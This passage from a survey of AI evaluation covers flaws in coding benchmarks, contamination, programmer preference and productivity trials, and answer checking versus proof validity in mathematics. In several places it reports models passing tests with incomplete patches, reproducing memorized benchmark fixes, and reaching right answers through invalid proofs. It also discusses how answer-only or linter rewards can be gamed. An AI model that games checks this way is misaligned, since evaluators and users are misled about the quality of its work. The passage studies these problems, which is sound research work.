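METR's comparison counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, METR used the 31 failing patches that maintainers had reviewed. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changes the results. But METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would cut the average gap to about 12 points.

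OpenAI looked for false fails where they were most likely and found many. It audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One issue asked pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.
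- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue didn't mention. The developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in one patch. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

These figures are compatible with METR's one issue in 27 because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, while METR's failing patches came from a wider range of issues. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full benchmark, but as models improve and solve most of the sound problems, the flawed ones account for a growing share of the remaining failures. False fails then hold down the strongest models' test scores, much as they did for the best image generators on GenEval.

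The flawed problems also make very high scores suspicious. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the public rankings at 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). It failed only 25 of the 500 problems, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found flawed. Some models may guess the required names from the style of the surrounding code, or may have memorized the answers.

OpenAI found evidence that its own model and others had memorized some of the problems. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and used it to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some of the problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned `edit_only`, a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't specify, because the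 model had memorized the release notes of a later version.

For these two reasons, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Such *contamination* could have inflated both of METR's measures, because a model that remembers the original fix can use it to pass the tests and to give the maintainers a patch much like one their project once merged.

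OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but soon withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that an automated pipeline flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Many had the same faults as before. Others had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches could pass. The engineers identified this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline, which suggests that automated review is less likely than human review to notice when tests let incomplete patches pass.

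The audits and METR's study therefore describe opposite errors in the same kind of checker. In METR's sample, false passes clearly outnumbered false fails. That balance may differ for newer models.

### Benchmarks built from maintainers' criteria

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The closest evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took more than 40 hours to prepare.

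Some of the maintainers' criteria are *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged. The rest cover less important matters of style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

The benchmark uses ordinary tests to check whether a patch works, and other methods to check what those tests miss. It runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't detect the bug. It also limits which files a patch may change and by how much. So that fewer correct patches fail, a language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the function names and error messages the agent chose. Another language model judges code quality against the maintainer's written criteria.

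One task from a C++ project shows what these criteria add. It required adding a helper function and using it to print every warning in the program. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainers had classed correct use of the helper as a blocker, so the patch failed.

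Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the first version of the benchmark, in June 2026. It got 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Digital Applied lists the same model at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on October 27, 2026, has larger tasks from more projects and adds criteria for thoroughness. For instance, if an issue reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, a thorough patch fixes it in both places. The table gives each model's score at its best setting for reasoning effort.

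| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

FrontierCode scores don't measure the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so Opus 5.5 cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts. More importantly, the maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and didn't review each new patch. FrontierCode checks much more than a set of tests does, but it still scores patches automatically, so a maintainer could reject a patch for a reason that nobody wrote down.

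Lu and colleagues say their benchmark makes far fewer errors than its rivals, but they inconsistently describe the same 81% figure as a reduction in false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro and as a reduction in all misclassifications. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier version, takes its results from Cognition's data. Epoch AI also notes that the models ran in different agent programs, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, which may explain part of the differences between the models.

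The lower scores on version 2.0 don't by themselves show that models are careless, because the tasks are also larger. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also has 43% more blockers than the original benchmark, and a patch has to clear all of them. Small error rates therefore compound, as they do with the atoms in GenEval 2. If errors are independent, a model that clears each blocker 95% of the time would clear all 10 blockers in 60% of its attempts, but all 14 in only 49%. At 98% per blocker, the drop would be only from 82% to 75%. Adding requirements can therefore widen the gaps between models. The eight models score within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0.

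## What programmers prefer and what helps them work

A maintainer reviews a patch once it is finished, but most programmers use a model while they are still writing code. Researchers have measured which model's code these programmers choose and how long their work takes. In choosing, programmers judge the code as a whole, though often quickly. The time their work takes is an outcome, and programmers can misjudge it.

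### Tests combined with checkable instructions

Programmers often ask for more than working code, such as short lines, comments in a certain format, or a particular library. *SWE-IF* (2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, examines whether a score that combines ordinary tests with checks for such requests matches people's preferences better than tests alone.

The researchers wrote 30 instructions and paired each with a small program that passes or fails code depending on whether it follows the instruction. For 27 of them, the program uses Ruff, a linter that inspects Python code without running it. One instruction limits lines to 79 characters. Another allows each function at most two branches, such as `if` statements and loops, and a third requires documentation in a standard format.

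The researchers gave each task in two benchmarks, one of everyday programming and one of contest problems, up to five extra instructions. A language model picked instructions to suit each task. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of the model's choices and found no irrelevant or conflicting instructions. The original tests still checked whether the code worked.

Models often failed to follow several instructions at once. When everyday tasks came with five instructions, Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of the instructions but followed all five on only 46.8% of tasks. Multiplying the success rates for single instructions accounts for the drop, as it did for the atoms in GenEval 2, since $0.856^5$ is 0.46. Adding instructions could also make the code less correct. With five instructions, o4-mini solved 71% of the contest problems, down from 81% with none.

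The researchers measured human preference using LMArena's blind-vote ratings for coding. They compared these ratings with each model's test score, its score for following a single instruction, and weighted mixes of the two. The paper's published scores give the following rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Tests alone | Instructions alone | Best mix | Weight on instructions in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
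| Everyday programming (30 models) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Contest problems (23 models) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 60% |

Voters' rankings of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-Coder were closer to the models' rankings on instructions than to those on the everyday tests. GPT-5 ranked 23rd of 30 on the tests, 7th on instructions and 3rd with voters. Qwen2.5-Coder ranked 10th on the tests, 24th on instructions and 29th with voters. DeepSeek V3 is an exception, as it had one of the lowest instruction scores but ranked 9th with voters.

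*SWE-IF* concludes that users care most about instruction following in everyday work and correctness in contest problems. Its data can't show this, because it compares both kinds of task with the same LMArena ratings. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the everyday tests separate the models poorly. All but two of the 30 models scored between 44% and 53% on those tests, while scores on the contest problems ranged from 22% to 85%.

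The advantage of the mix is also uncertain. The researchers chose the weight that best fitted the votes, so the mix could not do worse than either score alone. On everyday tasks, it improved on instructions alone by only 0.03. The best weight for those tasks was 70% by rank correlation but 40% by linear correlation, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much programmers value style.

LMArena's voters generally did not ask for lines of 79 characters. Models that follow such instructions well may simply be better in other ways that voters notice.

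### Votes cast while coding

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers inside their own editors. Its extension for VS Code, a widely used editor, shows two completions from different models, one above the other, where the programmer is typing. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, and the extension counts that choice as a vote. It randomizes their order and waits for both models to finish, so that a faster model gains no advantage. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

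The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the coding ranking on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Its correlations with three automatically scored coding benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) were between −0.15 and 0.10.

The results suggest that those benchmarks don't predict which completions programmers would accept, but ten models are too few to establish this. A measured correlation of 0.10 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and some of the comparisons covered fewer than ten.

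The tasks also differed. Most votes were about filling a gap in existing code, which many chat models had not learned to do, so they tended to repeat surrounding code or get the format wrong. Chi and colleagues reduced these errors with special prompts, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a gap-filling test from 56% to 73%. The votes therefore partly reflect a skill that the three benchmarks hardly measure. Programmers also voted quickly, in a median of seven seconds, which is rarely long enough to run the code.

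In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) had people run the code before they voted. Their site runs both programs side by side, and voters can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code. The researchers kept 4,731 votes on ten models, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest.

Zhuo and colleagues tested how much running the code matters by asking AI models to predict the votes with and without the programs' output. The models could choose either program or a tie. Most predicted better with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best model reached 66.2%. The output contains information that voters use, but it leaves much of their choice unexplained.

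Many of the choices were also close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds near-ties in 41% of BigCodeArena's comparisons, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena. It points out that people may also care about readability, efficiency and design, which they can't fully judge by running a program.

The largest current successor is Code Arena, where people compare complete web applications. According to Arena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, voters judge functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste. On December 4, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 165 models and 218,358 votes. GPT-6.2 Astra led the runner-up by 18 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 53% of their comparisons.

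Automatic scores can predict votes of this kind fairly well. *WebCraftBench* (2026) combines several automatic scores for each web application. The combined scores matched people's choices on 85% of 197 pairs from an internal copy of Code Arena, and most disagreements involved pairs with similar scores. But annotators had first corrected the votes they considered careless, so agreement with the raw votes could be lower.

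Comparing ranks is least informative among the best systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 problems. The top ten all solved the same 285 and all failed the same 51, so their order depended on the other 164. If voters rank those ten differently, it may be because the tests barely separate them.

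### Preference and speed in the same study

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured preference and speed for the same programmers. The models are long out of date, but the results show how far the two measures can diverge.

The study had 243 participants, about 80% of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete short tasks in an online editor, where hidden tests checked their solutions. A control group worked without AI. The others had either autocomplete or a chat window, powered by models of different strengths. The models had no description of the task unless the participant provided one, since an assistant in real use isn't automatically told what the programmer intends.

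Participants without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The table shows how that time changed with each model family and how often people used the models' output.

| Model family | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies people copied from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

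Stronger models generally saved more time, but only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant compared with no AI. The number of tasks people completed did not differ detectably between groups.

The time saved was not proportional to the gain in test scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster. The researchers later added a group that used GPT-4o, without random assignment, and found no significant difference in speed from the GPT-3.5 group.

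Mozannar and colleagues suggest that further gains on such benchmarks may eventually stop helping programmers. Their estimates are imprecise enough to allow other interpretations, with a 95% interval of 3% to 39% for the 23% gain and −11% to 25% for the 8% gain. AI cut the time for data manipulation by about 26% but made people about 11% slower on algorithmic problems, the kind in HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but HumanEval scores may have predicted time savings because they reflected models' general strength, not because people needed help with HumanEval's kind of problem.

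Programmers' preferences were a poor guide to how fast they worked. They worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2. Some complained that its autocomplete suggestions had little to do with their code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the other two families. How long people kept the code they accepted matched the time savings better, since they kept code from CodeLlama-34b longer than code from CodeLlama-7b.

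This mismatch comes mainly from one model, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be chance. GPT-3.5 saved the most time and had the highest acceptance rate. The study shows that acceptance rates can mislead, but it included too few models to establish how often.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The students in RealHumanEval worked on small, unfamiliar tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, instead followed 16 developers on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

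Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The error in the developers' estimates may matter more than the slowdown. METR (2025) considered this error a much more robust finding than the claim that AI slows developers down, which depended on the period and the setting. A programmer who sincerely reports working faster with a tool may therefore be working more slowly.

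In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
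| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates show a speedup, but both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and that the trial's estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

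Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time for six of them by 10% and for the other four by 50%. The average saving would be 26%. If the developer submits only the first six to a randomized trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Even a correctly randomized trial can therefore miss most of the benefit, because it randomizes only the tasks that developers submit.

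The trial's measurements have other problems. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which makes the time for each hard to define. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed depending on whether AI was allowed, so a shorter time does not always mean that the same work was done faster.

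*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large effect and did not present the figure as a best guess.

METR is considering other designs, such as short, intensive experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer to work always with AI or always without it. In May 2026, METR (2026) also launched a survey with separate questions about the speed and the value that AI tools add. METR acknowledges that people have trouble answering such questions accurately, as its first trial showed.

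Company data cover more developers than randomized trials do, but they have no random assignment. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Among 22,000 developers, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change rose several times faster. Teams that adopted AI may also have changed in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that saving time on writing code can create more work for reviewers, whose time METR's trials did not measure.

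Neither METR trial directly measures whether gains on tests make models more helpful to developers, because each compares work with AI to work without it. Between the two trials, models improved greatly on tests and the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a speedup, as one would expect if better test performance helped developers. But the tools, the tasks and the developers' experience with AI also changed, so the trials can't show how much of the difference came from the models' ability to pass tests.

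### From scoring quality to rewarding it

All these studies used existing models, so they can't show how training on tests alone affects the length or readability of code. *SWE-IF* recommends including its instructions in training as well as evaluation, but it doesn't report an experiment that does so. To test the effect directly, researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other also for passing the style checks. Programmers could then compare the code without knowing which copy wrote it, and researchers could time how long the programmers take to modify it.

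The weights that best predict votes would be a poor choice for such a reward. With 70% on instructions and 30% on tests, code that follows the instructions but doesn't work would score 0.7, while working code that ignores them would score 0.3. If a group were split evenly between the two, GRPO would give the broken code an advantage of +1 and the working code −1. The same weights can still predict votes across released models because those models usually do fairly well on both instructions and tests.

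Giving the style reward only when the tests pass would remove this problem. Broken code would then get a reward of 0, untidy working code 0.3 and tidy working code 1. But the linter can still pass bad code. A comment can have the required format and describe the function wrongly, and a model can meet the limit on branches by splitting one clear function into several that are hard to follow. *SWE-IF* acknowledges that its checks don't capture maintainability or elegance, so a model trained on them could learn to pass the linter without writing code that people find easier to change.

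## Right answers and valid proofs in mathematics

In mathematics, developers rank and train models largely on final answers because software can check them easily and almost perfectly. Experts judge whether the argument proves the result. A valid proof is not necessarily clear or enlightening.

Checking answers is difficult mainly because people write the same answer in different ways. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract each final answer and compare it with the known one, so that "all real numbers except −4" matches the same set written as two intervals. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions, rejecting eight right answers and accepting one wrong one. A checker like this rarely misreads what it scores, unlike GenEval's detector, but it doesn't assess the argument behind the answer.

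A wrong argument can easily reach a right answer. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A solver notices that $1=1$, $1+3=4$ and $1+3+5=9$, concludes that the first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$, and answers 2,500. The answer is right, but three cases don't establish the rule. A proof has to give a reason why the pattern continues, such as

$$
n^2-(n-1)^2=2n-1 ,
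$$

which shows that each square exceeds the one before it by exactly the next odd number.

The same habit fails on another well-known problem, which is to find the largest possible number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on it. With one to five points, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but with six points the count is 31, not 32. The solver's reasoning is equally bad on both problems, but an answer checker gives full marks for the first.

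### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often this happens. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their country's selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then $(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904$, so $p$ is about 5%.

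The researchers could compare answers with proofs for 112 of the problems, which came from MathArena, a benchmark of 2025 contests that scores only final answers. They kept solutions with the right answer and had the judges read the arguments. A fully valid proof can't end in a wrong answer, so false fails hardly arise here, and the level gap is the share of false passes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by about 8 points and o3's by almost 30.

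The paper also states that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, which could mean 59.5% of all the problems or only of those it answered correctly. The first reading fits the other figures better. It implies that o3 answered between about 85% and 89% of the problems correctly, depending on whether the drop of almost 30% is relative or in percentage points. Under the second reading, o3's accuracy would be about 73%, which seems too low for a benchmark that Dekoninck and colleagues describe as nearing saturation. If the first, more likely reading is correct, about two-thirds of o3's right answers came with a valid proof, compared with more than nine-tenths of Gemini's.

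Grading errors matter more for Gemini than for o3. If judges wrongly reject 5% of valid proofs, about half of Gemini's 8-point loss could be grading error, while o3's loss would shrink by only a few points. But most disagreements between judges arose because one had overlooked an error, and overlooked errors make both models look better than they are. Either way, the difference of about 20 points between the two models is too large to be chance, even though they score almost the same on answers alone.

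Right answers with flawed proofs were more common on harder problems and in geometry. The models also rarely admitted that they couldn't solve a problem. They did so in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the researchers analyzed across the wider collection, and all but five of those were by o3.

### Contest proofs in 2025

An earlier paper, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the first of them within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times, and judges scored every solution out of 7. The leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that check only answers, but most of the 11 models earned less than 5% of the points on the USAMO. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 added later, earned 30%.

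The judges noticed habits that may have come from training on final answers. Models generalized from small cases without proof, and many put an answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. One problem asked for all positive integers $k$ for which a certain expression is always a whole number. The Qwen team's model QwQ worked out that every even $k$ qualifies, then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that bases its reward on a boxed answer. This explanation is plausible, but they studied finished models and didn't test it with a training experiment.

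Luong and colleagues built a larger comparison, IMO-Bench. It includes 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs, half basic and half advanced. Human experts scored each proof out of 7. The table shows, for seven of the models, the percentage of short-answer problems answered correctly and the percentage of available points earned on proofs.

| Model | Right answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
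|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37.0 | 18.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |

The answers and proofs are for different problems, so the gap between a model's answer and proof scores means little, but the gains from one model to another are informative. R1, which DeepSeek trained with an answer checker, beat V3 by 24 points on answers and 10 on basic proofs, but did no better on advanced proofs. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO beat Grok 4 by only 7 points on answers but by 47 on advanced proofs. R1 and o3 scored almost the same on answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many points on basic proofs and five times as many on advanced ones.

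Answer scores did separate weak models from strong ones. Across the 13 models with both answer and proof scores, the rank correlation between answer scores and proof scores is 0.88 for basic proofs and 0.83 for advanced proofs. As with the programming benchmarks, how much a gain in answers transfers to proofs depends heavily on which two models are compared.

Comparing proof scores between studies is riskier. IMO-Bench includes the six USAMO problems that Petrov and colleagues used, and both teams tested the May 2025 version of R1. Petrov's judges gave it 30% of the points, including full marks for all four attempts at the first problem. Luong's experts, who graded one attempt per problem, gave it no points. o3, however, scored higher with Luong's experts (52%) than with Petrov's judges (22%). Luck can hardly explain the R1 result, so the grading standards or the way the teams ran the models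 must have differed.

### Research proofs in late 2026

These scores are now a poor guide to what AI can prove. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list several open problems that AI settled in 2026. In May, an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

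In some of these cases, the answer can be checked without a separate proof. The Jacobian conjecture holds that if a certain determinant of a map defined by polynomials is a nonzero constant, the map has an inverse that is also defined by polynomials. A computer can verify a counterexample by checking that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place.

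Most results aren't like this. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), only 78 of them are counterexamples. The rest are mostly general proofs, so a person or a program has to check the reasoning. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together about 5% of the results.

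For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. A lucky guess therefore can't pass. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass.

The newest proofs graded by experts come from First Proof, a project where mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved but not published. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten research problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help. About 30 experts graded the anonymized proofs, scoring exposition and citations separately from correctness (First Proof, 2026). Details of the systems come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

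| System | Underlying models | Correct proofs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this threshold allows minor, easily fixed errors, so the proofs counted as correct in the table are not necessarily flawless.

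The negative scores meant that a system could do better by submitting nothing than by submitting a doubtful proof. If a valid proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1, a proof that is valid with probability $p$ scores $2p-1$ on average, so submitting it raises the expected score only when $p$ is above one half. Siege withheld five proofs and got three of its other five right. An answer checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else does not penalize guessing.

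In First Proof's previous round, which ended in June, the best system got six or seven of ten problems basically right, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five (Scientific American, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). The problems and the scoring both changed between rounds, so *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the rounds. Ten problems is also a small sample, so a score of 7 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

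The strongest systems can now write valid proofs for problems much harder than the contest problems on which most models failed in 2025. GPT-6 Astra still failed to produce an acceptable proof for three of the ten problems in First Proof. First Proof doesn't score answers separately, so we can't tell from its results whether the gap between right answers and valid proofs has closed. ProofCouncil did better than Astra by having several models work on each problem, but it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

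Success also depends on how people choose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 interesting and difficult open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and required solutions in Lean with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and four other AI models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom include failures because announcements of solved problems usually leave them out.

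### What training on final answers changes

If a model with o3's record in *The Open Proof Corpus* were trained by RLVR with an answer checker, about a third of its rewards would go to flawed arguments. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of the pitfalls of such training, had already found a notable gap between right answers and correct proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues confirmed the gap on an established answer benchmark.

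Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked more closely at what such training improves. The study compared 20 released models trained this way with the models they started from, on mathematics and physics problems. It divided the gain in right answers into three parts:

- *Finishing* is reaching an answer before the limit on the length of the response, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).
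- *Reliability* is being right more often once finished.
- *Reach* is success on problems that the original model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the original's success on problems where the trained model did the same.

Leaving reach aside, suppose a model finishes a share $f$ of its attempts and gets a share $r$ of those right. Its score is $fr$, and the change in the score is

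$$
\Delta(fr)=\underbrace{\Delta f\cdot r_{\text{after}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{before}}\cdot\Delta r}_{\text{reliability}} .
$$

In an invented example, training raises $f$ from 60% to 90% and $r$ from 70% to 80%, so the score rises from 42% to 72%. Of those 30 points, 24 come from finishing and only 6 from reliability.

In Yang's results, finishing accounted for 82% of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and much of this was due to length. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44% at that limit but 80% with 64,000, above the trained models' 68%.

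For 16 of the 20 models, the limit used in training was generous enough that the original model nearly always finished, and most of the gain was in reliability. On physics problems, reliability added an average of 3.2 points to these models' scores, and finishing added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more attempts by the original model or a closer reading, that remained true of only 3.5% of them.

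The training seems mainly to have made models better at using steps they could already produce. In a random sample of 40 problems that the original model solved only occasionally, a language model looked for the step that made the trained model's solution succeed. It found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the original model's other attempts. On another 12 problems, the two solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in how the checker graded it. Some of the apparent gain in reliability may therefore come from writing answers in a form the checker accepts.

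Better use of familiar steps would probably make proofs valid more often too, but Yang scored only final answers, not proofs. The study also covers only models with at most 32 billion parameters, all built from models that could already reason at length. Other researchers have reported that longer training does let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Rewarding verified steps

An alternative is to reward the steps of an argument as well as its answer. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, using logic puzzles that are written in words and come with a formal version of their premises. In their method, Proof-R1, the model writes down the earlier facts each step uses, the conclusion it reaches, and the rule of logic it applies.

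A solver then tests whether the facts could all be true while the conclusion is false, and rejects the step if they could. Suppose a puzzle states that all managers have access to a building and that Alex isn't a manager. A model might conclude that Alex has no access. The solver would reject this step because both facts could be true and Alex could still have access, perhaps because engineers have it too.

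Proof-R1 gives each step a reward of 1 if it passes every check, 0.3 if it follows from its facts but misapplies the rule, and 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow but its format is right. Later steps can build only on conclusions that have passed. Proof-R1 also rewards the model for the right answer, but credits only the steps that the answer depends on.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models with and without the step checks, which comes close to changing only the reward. These are the results on the hard puzzles, in percent.

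| Model | Step checks in the reward | Right answers | Steps that follow from their facts | Steps that also apply the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 37.9 | 40.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 44.9 | 58.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.3 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.2 |

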